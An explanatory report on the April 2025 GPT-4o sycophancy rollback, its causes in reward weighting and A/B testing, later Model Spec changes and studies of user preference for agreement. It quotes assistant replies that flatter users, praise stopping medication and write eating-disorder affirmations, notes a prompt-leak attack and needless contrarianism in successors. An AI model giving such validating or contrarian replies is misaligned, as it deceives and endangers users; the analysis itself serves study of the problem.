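# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the reception of its colder successors

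## How ChatGPT's manner is set, and what sycophancy means

ChatGPT is a conversational assistant made by the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which OpenAI revises or replaces several times a year. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model (the one used unless a user chooses another), and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, and many users called it cold. Users of later versions complained that they lectured and contradicted people needlessly. In everyday speech, all these complaints are about agreeableness, which covers both a pleasant tone and a readiness to agree. It is less clear whether agreeableness is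 a single trait that a company could turn up or down.

An invented exchange helps to distinguish the parts of sycophancy. Suppose a user wants to leave her job and spend her savings on a phone-repair van. Her forecast assumes she will do forty repairs a day, alone, at forty-five minutes each, which comes to thirty hours of work a day. She asks ChatGPT what it thinks of the plan. Here are four possible replies.

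| | Agrees with the plan | Disagrees with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "What a lovely idea, and you've clearly put your heart into it. Go for it!" | "I can see how much this means to you. Forty repairs would take thirty hours a day, though, so please redo the forecast before you resign." |
| **Curt** | "The plan works. Buy the van." | "The plan fails. Forty repairs take thirty hours." |

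Tone is how an answer is worded (warm, curt, formal, effusive), apart from its claims. Substance is what the answer claims or advises, including whether it agrees with the user. The table's rows differ in tone and its columns differ in substance.

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, whether by flattering them, agreeing with them or validating harmful feelings and plans. Either of the replies that approve the van can be sycophantic, even "The plan works. Buy the van", which has no warmth. The reply about the thirty hours is warm but not sycophantic.

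A single reply rarely proves sycophancy, since a model that got the multiplication wrong would also approve the van. A tester would have to submit the same plan again with a different opinion, perhaps presenting it as a rival's plan that the user thinks is foolish. If the verdict changes with the opinion, it depends on what the user thinks rather than on the arithmetic.

If the forecast were instead eight repairs a day, or six hours' work, a reply that still called the workload impossible would be contrarianism, which means disagreeing with or correcting the user when their statement gives no reason to. Pushback is an objection to something mistaken or harmful that the user has said. The same reply would be pushback if the forecast were forty repairs, so nobody can tell the two apart from the reply alone. An overcorrection is a fix for one fault that produces the opposite fault, as when a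 company trains a model out of flattery and gets contrarianism instead.

Some sycophancy can't be identified by checking a reply against facts. OpenAI first described the April 2025 update as overly flattering or agreeable. Three days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) widened the description to include validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Calling that kind of reply sycophantic requires a view of what would serve the user, and people will disagree about that more than they disagree about checkable facts.

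### How OpenAI makes an update

In the same May 2025 post, OpenAI describes how it updates a model. It starts with a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text and can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering people. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model answers. Each major update to GPT-4o involved a new round of post-training.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The model learns to imitate their manner as well as their content. If the examples tend to open with a kind word, the new model's answers probably will too.

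OpenAI next trains the model with reinforcement learning. It gives the model a prompt, scores the responses the model writes, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals, and OpenAI uses several at once. It tries to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. Thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers, can supply a signal of whether users like them.

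The signals have different weights, and OpenAI stresses that these weights shape the model's behaviour. It gave no figures, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose the two replies that reject the van score the same for correctness. The warm reply scores 8 out of 10 for being liked and 3 for brevity, while the curt reply scores 4 and 9. If liking counts double, the warm reply leads by 19 to 17. If brevity counts double, the curt reply leads by 22 to 14. Training would push the model towards one manner or the other, depending on the weights, without changing its verdict on the van.

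That case is easy because both replies had the same substance. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that is both warm and approving, the rating doesn't show whether she liked the warmth or the approval. Training on such ratings can therefore change both tone and substance, even if nobody at the company intended it.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combines them into a single candidate. As of May 2025 the candidate went through several kinds of check:

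- offline evaluations, which are sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness;
- spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it feels to use (OpenAI's informal name for these is "vibe checks");
- safety evaluations, which could block a launch and dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users;
- a small A/B test.

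In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The test usefully measures what people choose, but a user who happily acts on bad advice also counts in the new version's favour. It also may not show what people are responding to. In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted in its *Model Release Notes* that it could not describe exactly how the responses differed.

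### What can change without retraining

OpenAI can also alter ChatGPT's manner without changing the trained model. A conversation reaches the model as a list of messages, and OpenAI begins every list with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* that users may not know the system prompt exists. An instruction to be more conversational takes effect as soon as OpenAI adds it to the prompt. On 22 January 2026, for example, the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through the system prompt. ("Instant" models answer quickly, while "Thinking" models reason at length first.) It updated the same model again on 10 February, in both ChatGPT and the API, and described the new tone as more measured and grounded.

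Programmers use the API to access models, which can behave differently there than on the ChatGPT website and app. Developers write their own standing instructions for the products they build on the API. Users can also partly adjust ChatGPT's manner through custom instructions that apply to all their conversations and, more recently, through a menu for style, warmth and emoji.

The model name that users see therefore identifies a model only loosely. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025, all under the same name. According to the release notes, GPT-4o began using emoji more enthusiastically in January 2025, then used fewer after an update in March. Two people who complained about "GPT-4o" a few months apart might have been describing noticeably different assistants. Test results for GPT-4o also need a date and a note of whether the tester used ChatGPT or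 the API.

### OpenAI's written rule on sycophancy

One of the OpenAI reward signals described above measures how well responses fit the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI released a first draft in May 2024. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) defines model behaviour as the way models respond to users, including tone, personality and response length.

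The edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) in force when the faulty GPT-4o update went out was dated 11 April 2025, two weeks earlier. OpenAI included a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" because, it said, sycophancy erodes trust. Under this section, the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not vary with the user's phrasing. The assistant may acknowledge or empathise with a user's opinion, but should not change its own stance solely to agree. For subjective matters, such as a request for criticism of someone's work, OpenAI wanted constructive feedback from a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Elsewhere in the document, it ruled out white lies.

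OpenAI illustrated these rules with sample replies, including two to a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal in a hotel room. The acceptable and unacceptable replies have nearly the same tone, and both warmly praise the poem's specific detail. The acceptable reply also suggests an improvement and mentions that the poem departs from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. OpenAI faulted the other reply for not mentioning the pattern.

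In a second sample, a user shows the assistant a short definition of the US electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". One reply calls the definition great and would change nothing. OpenAI labelled this reply sycophantic, even though it contradicts the user's stated opinion. Presumably OpenAI imagined that the user had written the definition and would enjoy the praise. It labelled a reply that agreed with the complaint "not constructive" instead. By OpenAI's labels, a reply can flatter a user while disagreeing with them, so a test that counts only how often a model agrees would miss the flattering reply.

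Users can override the rule against sycophancy, but only by asking outright. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and it gave "Don't be sycophantic" the level called "user", which means that hints and context are not enough to set it aside. ChatGPT may give a poem nothing but compliments if the user asks for that, but it should still mention missing syllables if the user only seems to hope for praise.

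OpenAI kept the section word for word in the 27 October 2025 edition, six months after the withdrawal. According to the release notes, it also extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. In those cases, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. OpenAI added a section on users' connections to the wider world, which discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In August 2026, it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

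The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and differs more. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (fidelity to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and removed most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The company argues that the form of an answer should adapt to each user, based on preferences inferred from the user's comments and context. It kept stricter guidance on objectivity. Users and developers may explicitly request an answer from a given perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what the person seems to want to hear.

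In practice this is close to the 2025 rule, which already let the model follow explicit requests but not hints. The new wording separates tone from substance more sharply. A model may infer from context that a user likes brisk answers and give them, but it may not tell her that her van will make money because it infers that she would like to hear it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice but objected to the loss of whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI had described the cuts as the removal of style guidance, and thezvi replied that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The objection has some force, because care for a user can affect what an assistant mentions as well as how gently it says it.

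The Model Spec is a statement of aims. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and said the same of the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI had already published the rule against sycophancy when the April 2025 update reached users.

### The releases in order

The table covers the changes that matter most for the later history. Exact days come from OpenAI's release notes.

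| Date | Release or change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Update to GPT-4o | OpenAI altered how the model responds, then reverted the update by 29 April |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Became the default model for all logged-in users |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Succeeded GPT-5; left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Succeeded GPT-5.1; OpenAI revised the Instant version's manner in January and February 2026 |
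| 13 February 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o | OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT and left the API unchanged for the time being |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | OpenAI promised fewer caveats and dead ends and less "overly declarative phrasing" |

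## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI promised stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics and better timing in saving memories, the details about a user that ChatGPT carries over between conversations. It also mentioned "subtle changes" to the way the model responds, meant to make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards something productive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update improved both intelligence and personality. But by 26 April he had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for praises lavishly) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

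### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback. Complaints were increasing on Reddit and X, and a user of OpenAI's forum collected the titles of several popular Reddit posts in a thread called *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*. One poster wrote that in fewer than six messages the model had taken them for a prophet sent by God. Another asked whether ChatGPT was "love bombing" them, a term for overwhelming someone with affection to gain influence over them.

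By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On 29 April Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

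OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April, blaming the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer post on 2 May described the training changes and the checks that had failed.

Sources disagree about which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024. In their New York Times reconstruction, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) identify it as one from late March 2025 that staff called "GG". The March date fits better because OpenAI said it had restored the previous version, and its release notes record a GPT-4o update on 27 March.

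The rollback removed the worst version, but GG had problems of its own. During the backlash, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which included GG, had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They also report that Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Reddit users had complained of a "praise bias" since the start of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), so the rollback did not return ChatGPT to a version that predated the complaints.

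### Flattery and harmful approval

The best-known answer from those days was to a Reddit user who proposed a joke business selling, literally, "shit on a stick". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. People laughed at the praise, but the suggestion to invest was also bad advice.

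Other answers were closer to pure flattery. When one user remarked that a vase resembled a photograph by the Czech photographer Josef Sudek, the model called the user "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". When another user complained that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic, the model agreed and added that noticing this showed more self-awareness than most people have. The model was right to agree, so only the compliment was sycophantic. Both exchanges appear in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

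The answers that alarmed people approved of something dangerous:

- A Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication. It answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honor your journey," according to SiliconANGLE.
- A user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls received praise for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, includes this case.
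- A user who was feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* takes from Bloomberg.

The eating-disorder reply does what the user asked, in the form they requested. It contains no compliments, so a check for excessive praise would probably not have flagged it.

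Several of these users were testing the model rather than confiding in it, but that hardly excuses the replies, because the model could not distinguish a test from a sincere message. Screenshots are weak evidence of how often such replies occurred, since people share the most striking ones, and a screenshot rarely shows the custom instructions or saved memories that may have influenced the answer. The claim that ChatGPT supported terrorism has the weakest evidence. VentureBeat had only a user's description of an "open endorsement", and Georgetown Law qualified the claim with "allegedly".

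### The emergency system prompt

OpenAI did not publish the prompt it changed on Sunday night. The text is known because a user called elder_plinius had extracted both versions with a prompt-leak attack, a message that gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions. The programmer Simon Willison compares them and gives the main passages in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), from the leaked-prompt collection CL4R1T4S, has a fuller text.

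| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Adapt to the user's tone and preference; "match the user's vibe" | "Engage warmly yet honestly"; be direct |
| Flattery | No instruction | Avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
| Standard to keep to | "Authentic conversation" and "genuine curiosity" | Professionalism and "grounded honesty" |
| Follow-up questions | A "very simple" one when natural, and no more unless asked | A "general" one when natural, and no more unless asked |

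The old instructions told the model to match the user's manner, so an excited or grandiose message would get an excited or grandiose answer if the model followed them. The new instructions set a fixed manner but still called for warmth, so OpenAI was not trying to remove flattery by making the model cold. They did not specifically address medication, delusions or risky plans, so any restraint on the worst replies would have had to come from the general requirement to be honest.

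OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the trouble, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison, who had at first blamed the phrase, added a correction with both points. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had encouraged the belief that the phrase was responsible when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The new wording was a stopgap while the company replaced the model.

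OpenAI said the prompt change was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it gave no measurement of the effect. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that prompting could not fully solve the problem because training had already built the sycophancy into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session covered by VentureBeat that system prompts were too blunt for teaching a model something like disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI's actions support both views, since it went ahead with the full rollback on Monday even though the new prompt was already in place.

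### Why the checks let the update through

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, partly through a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI had a published rule against sycophancy, but none of the tests it required before a launch checked whether a new model followed it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to copy the user), but the company had not yet made their work part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competing AI company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

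The A/B test also favoured the update. OpenAI reported only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had built many candidates and tested a handful of them with users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the sycophantic candidate, known internally as "HH", and were more likely to come back to it daily.

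People in the trial liked a model that caused an outcry within days, possibly because an A/B test compares totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each rate one reply. The old version pleases 700 of them and the new one pleases 750, but two of the new replies encourage somebody to stop taking medication they need. The new version still wins, even if both of those people object. Time may also have played a part, as OpenAI suggested on 29 April, since a compliment that pleases someone once can become tiresome by the tenth conversation.

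The people who complained may also have differed from those in the trial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. Jang acknowledged that some people enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, especially for brainstorming, while others found it cringeworthy. OpenAI has not published the trial's figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each explanation contributed. The backlash doesn't prove that most users disliked the update, and the update could have been unsafe even if most users liked it.

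OpenAI said that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly "off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing because some testers were more worried about tone and style. Tone was perhaps the most visible sign of the sycophancy, but if a tester reported that the model gushed, a manager could easily treat that as a matter of taste.

The testers' impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. On 2 May it called this "the wrong call". In a comment that day, included in his *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the people who had used the model.

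The New York Times reconstruction matches OpenAI's account on that central point but describes a clearer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this happened before the launch, as the order of the story implies, staff had already identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's sentence could still be literally true if nobody entered the word in the formal test results.

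The reporters also give more weight to commercial measures than OpenAI did. They report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025 under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a fair reason to collect the figure, but it is weak evidence of usefulness here because a model that flatters people and keeps conversations going could also raise it.

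Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account of the internal argument relies on interviewees' memories and doesn't name the person who made the final decision. But several employees support its most important additions, and OpenAI's own account had already conceded that the company gave user data more weight than the testers' views.

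### Early criticism

Much of the early criticism concerned power over users. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, warned that training models to please people at the expense of honesty is dangerous, and said that other companies' models had the same problem. The artist nearcyan asked OpenAI on X to take more responsibility for its influence over "millions of real people". VentureBeat reported both comments.

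Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought people had noticed the sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and he expected later systems to flatter more skilfully. The A/B result makes his worry more serious, because even this clumsy version had pleased the people who tried it. A subtler one might have passed the same test without any public outcry.

Georgetown Law described the failure as part of a longer history of cuts to safety work. OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable future systems, in May 2024, and the Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that the company was giving safety testing less time and fewer resources. The connection to this launch is circumstantial. More staff might have finished a sycophancy test sooner, but some people at OpenAI did object to the model, and the company released it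 anyway.

Others doubted that a rollback could solve the problem. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo said that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Jang said that earlier efforts to stop models from inventing facts had made them hedge compulsively. This report counts that as an overcorrection, and it predates the attempts to fix GPT-4o's sycophancy.

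### OpenAI's promises and their fate

On 29 April and 2 May, OpenAI promised to change its checks, its announcements and the choices it gave users. Outsiders can verify only some of these changes.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Treat personality and other behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results look good | Unclear. The release notes record launches, so they can't show which candidates OpenAI held back |
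| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | OpenAI said on 2 May 2025 that it was doing this. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found no independent verification |
| In some cases, run an opt-in "alpha" trial before launch | No mention in the model release notes up to August 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates | Mostly kept, with lapses |
| Explain the known limitations of incremental updates | Done in June 2025, but rarely since |
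| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept by late 2025 |
| Draw on wider public input | Partly kept. OpenAI used public input in its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec |

OpenAI said only that it planned to introduce an alpha trial "in some cases", and it may have run such trials without recording them in these notes. Its promise to block launches is even harder to check, because the company could withdraw fewer bad updates in public either by keeping the promise or through luck.

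Before April 2025, OpenAI had sometimes told users very little about small updates. It admitted on 2 May that it hadn't proactively announced the faulty update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Afterwards it published notes on quite minor changes. On 12 May 2025, for example, it described a change to the instructions that tell GPT-4o when to generate an image. In February 2026, it announced a change in GPT-5.2 Instant's tone that Altman called "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). A month later, it said GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases, such as "You'll never believe…".

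OpenAI did not always keep this promise. In June 2025, about a month after making it, the company withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, that it had released less than a week earlier. The only entry for that version is the notice of its withdrawal. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning under some settings, and accidentally shortened it under another, but the entry explaining this is dated 4 February. Neither change was about flattery, but the promise covered updates to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not".

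OpenAI kept its promise about limitations less well. It listed known faults in a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice feature, including occasional unintended sounds that resembled advertisements or background music, but its notes on the tone changes of early 2026 list only improvements. The omission is awkward because the April 2025 fault was a side effect of changes that OpenAI had also described as improvements.

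On 29 October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT to "reduce overly flattering language". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that the update applied to Free and Go users and to people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only after reaching their message limits, when ChatGPT can switch them to another model. OpenAI did not change their main GPT-6 model.

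## How rewarding user ratings could produce flattery

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI believes the April update flattered users because several changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which it says "had been holding sycophancy in check". These were a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to memory and data. The company adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

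OpenAI hedged most of this, writing only that each change "may have played a part". It did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight any signal carried. It also did not report an ablation, in which researchers retrain the same model with one change left out. That would have been the most direct way to find out which change mattered.

Part of OpenAI's explanation is easy to follow, because a new reward signal competes with the old ones for influence over training. But memory and fresher data are not reward signals, and OpenAI did not explain how they could have weakened one. This is a guess, but the primary signal may have been worse at detecting flattery in answers that drew on remembered details about the user.

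It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained on thumbs data before. On 29 April it described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as if this were routine, but three days later it said the update had added a reward based on that feedback. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had used the ratings differently before, such as to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

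Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, reporting that teams at OpenAI examined how the company had made the April model and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This fits OpenAI's post, since giving ratings more weight leaves less for everything else. But both accounts come from inside OpenAI, so neither independently confirms the other.

### How a small change of weight can reverse a result

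An invented example shows how user ratings could make a flattering answer score higher overall. Suppose the woman with the phone-repair van asks about her forecast again, and the model writes two answers. The frank one scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the primary reward has weight 1 − *w*, an answer's total is its primary score times (1 − *w*) plus its ratings score times *w*.

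| Weight on ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The totals change gradually, but the answers swap rank at one third. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, even if its lead is tiny, so the model's behaviour can change much more abruptly than the totals.

Some training methods turn a small difference between scores into a large one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, uses one called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's spread. With only two answers, scores of 0.71 and 0.69 become roughly +1 and −1, and so would scores of 0.9 and 0.1. In the example, raising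 the ratings weight from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore switch the training from fully encouraging the frank answer to fully encouraging the flattering one. OpenAI has not said whether it trained GPT-4o this way.

A real model answers a huge variety of prompts, and the flattering answer would overtake the other at a different rating weight for each. If those weights were widely scattered, flattery would increase gradually as ratings counted for more. It would appear suddenly only if many of the weights were close together, and a single example can't show whether they are.

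The example also can't show what weights OpenAI used, because the tipping point depends on the invented scores. If the flattering answer's primary reward were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the ratings would need a weight of about 0.56 to reverse the order. OpenAI could therefore reduce flattery either by giving ratings less weight or by lowering the primary reward for flattering answers. If users rated the two answers equally, no weight on their ratings could put the flattering answer ahead, so OpenAI's explanation holds only if users tend to rate agreement more highly.

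### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

In an early study of this question, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. A person had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful answers. The effects were small, with no single feature changing the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6%.

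AI companies often use such choices to train a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for convincing answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time.

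The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the preference model may have been rewarding fuller answers. The researchers had also used a preference model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic answer. Explained corrections did better, which suggests that an assistant can make disagreement more acceptable by giving its reasons.

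Human judges also tended to prefer the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These judges were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they had no internet access. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users judging replies to their own opinions, so those ratings may favour agreement more strongly.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the same preference model, sycophancy did not always increase. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant repeated such mistakes more often and became more likely to adjust its feedback on a piece of writing to the user's opinion of it. Some sycophancy was already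 present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

### When agreement is deserved

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the two. They used three datasets of human choices between answers, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, and had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

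| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference was also often strongest where the user deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

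But their results are less reassuring for ChatGPT. Thumbs data most resembles data from Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers. Those users preferred agreement much more strongly when their moral claims were invalid, and their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. The resemblance is imperfect because Arena users choose between two answers, usually from different models, while ChatGPT users rate one answer and may not rate it at all.

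Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on a collection in which people mostly reward deserved agreement might still learn the broader lesson that agreeing with the user earns a reward. They did not train a model on these collections, so they could not check this.

### Experiments on ratings and judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophantic advice affects people and how they rate it. The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. Their 2026 article of the same title, in *Science*, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants.

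In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum. The forum's users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

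| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and users who mistake approval for impartial judgement have no reason to rate it lower.

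The experiment on style helps to separate the effects of warmth and approval, which a thumbs-up combines. Participants rated approving replies higher in quality, but a warm style made no significant difference to their ratings. At least in these disputes, people responded more to substance than to tone, so making a model curter would not remove the incentive to approve.

The design probably overstates how much people like flattery itself, because the alternative was always a disapproving reply, and some participants may have rated it lower because they disliked criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. All the participants were in the United States, and they rated the model right after using it.

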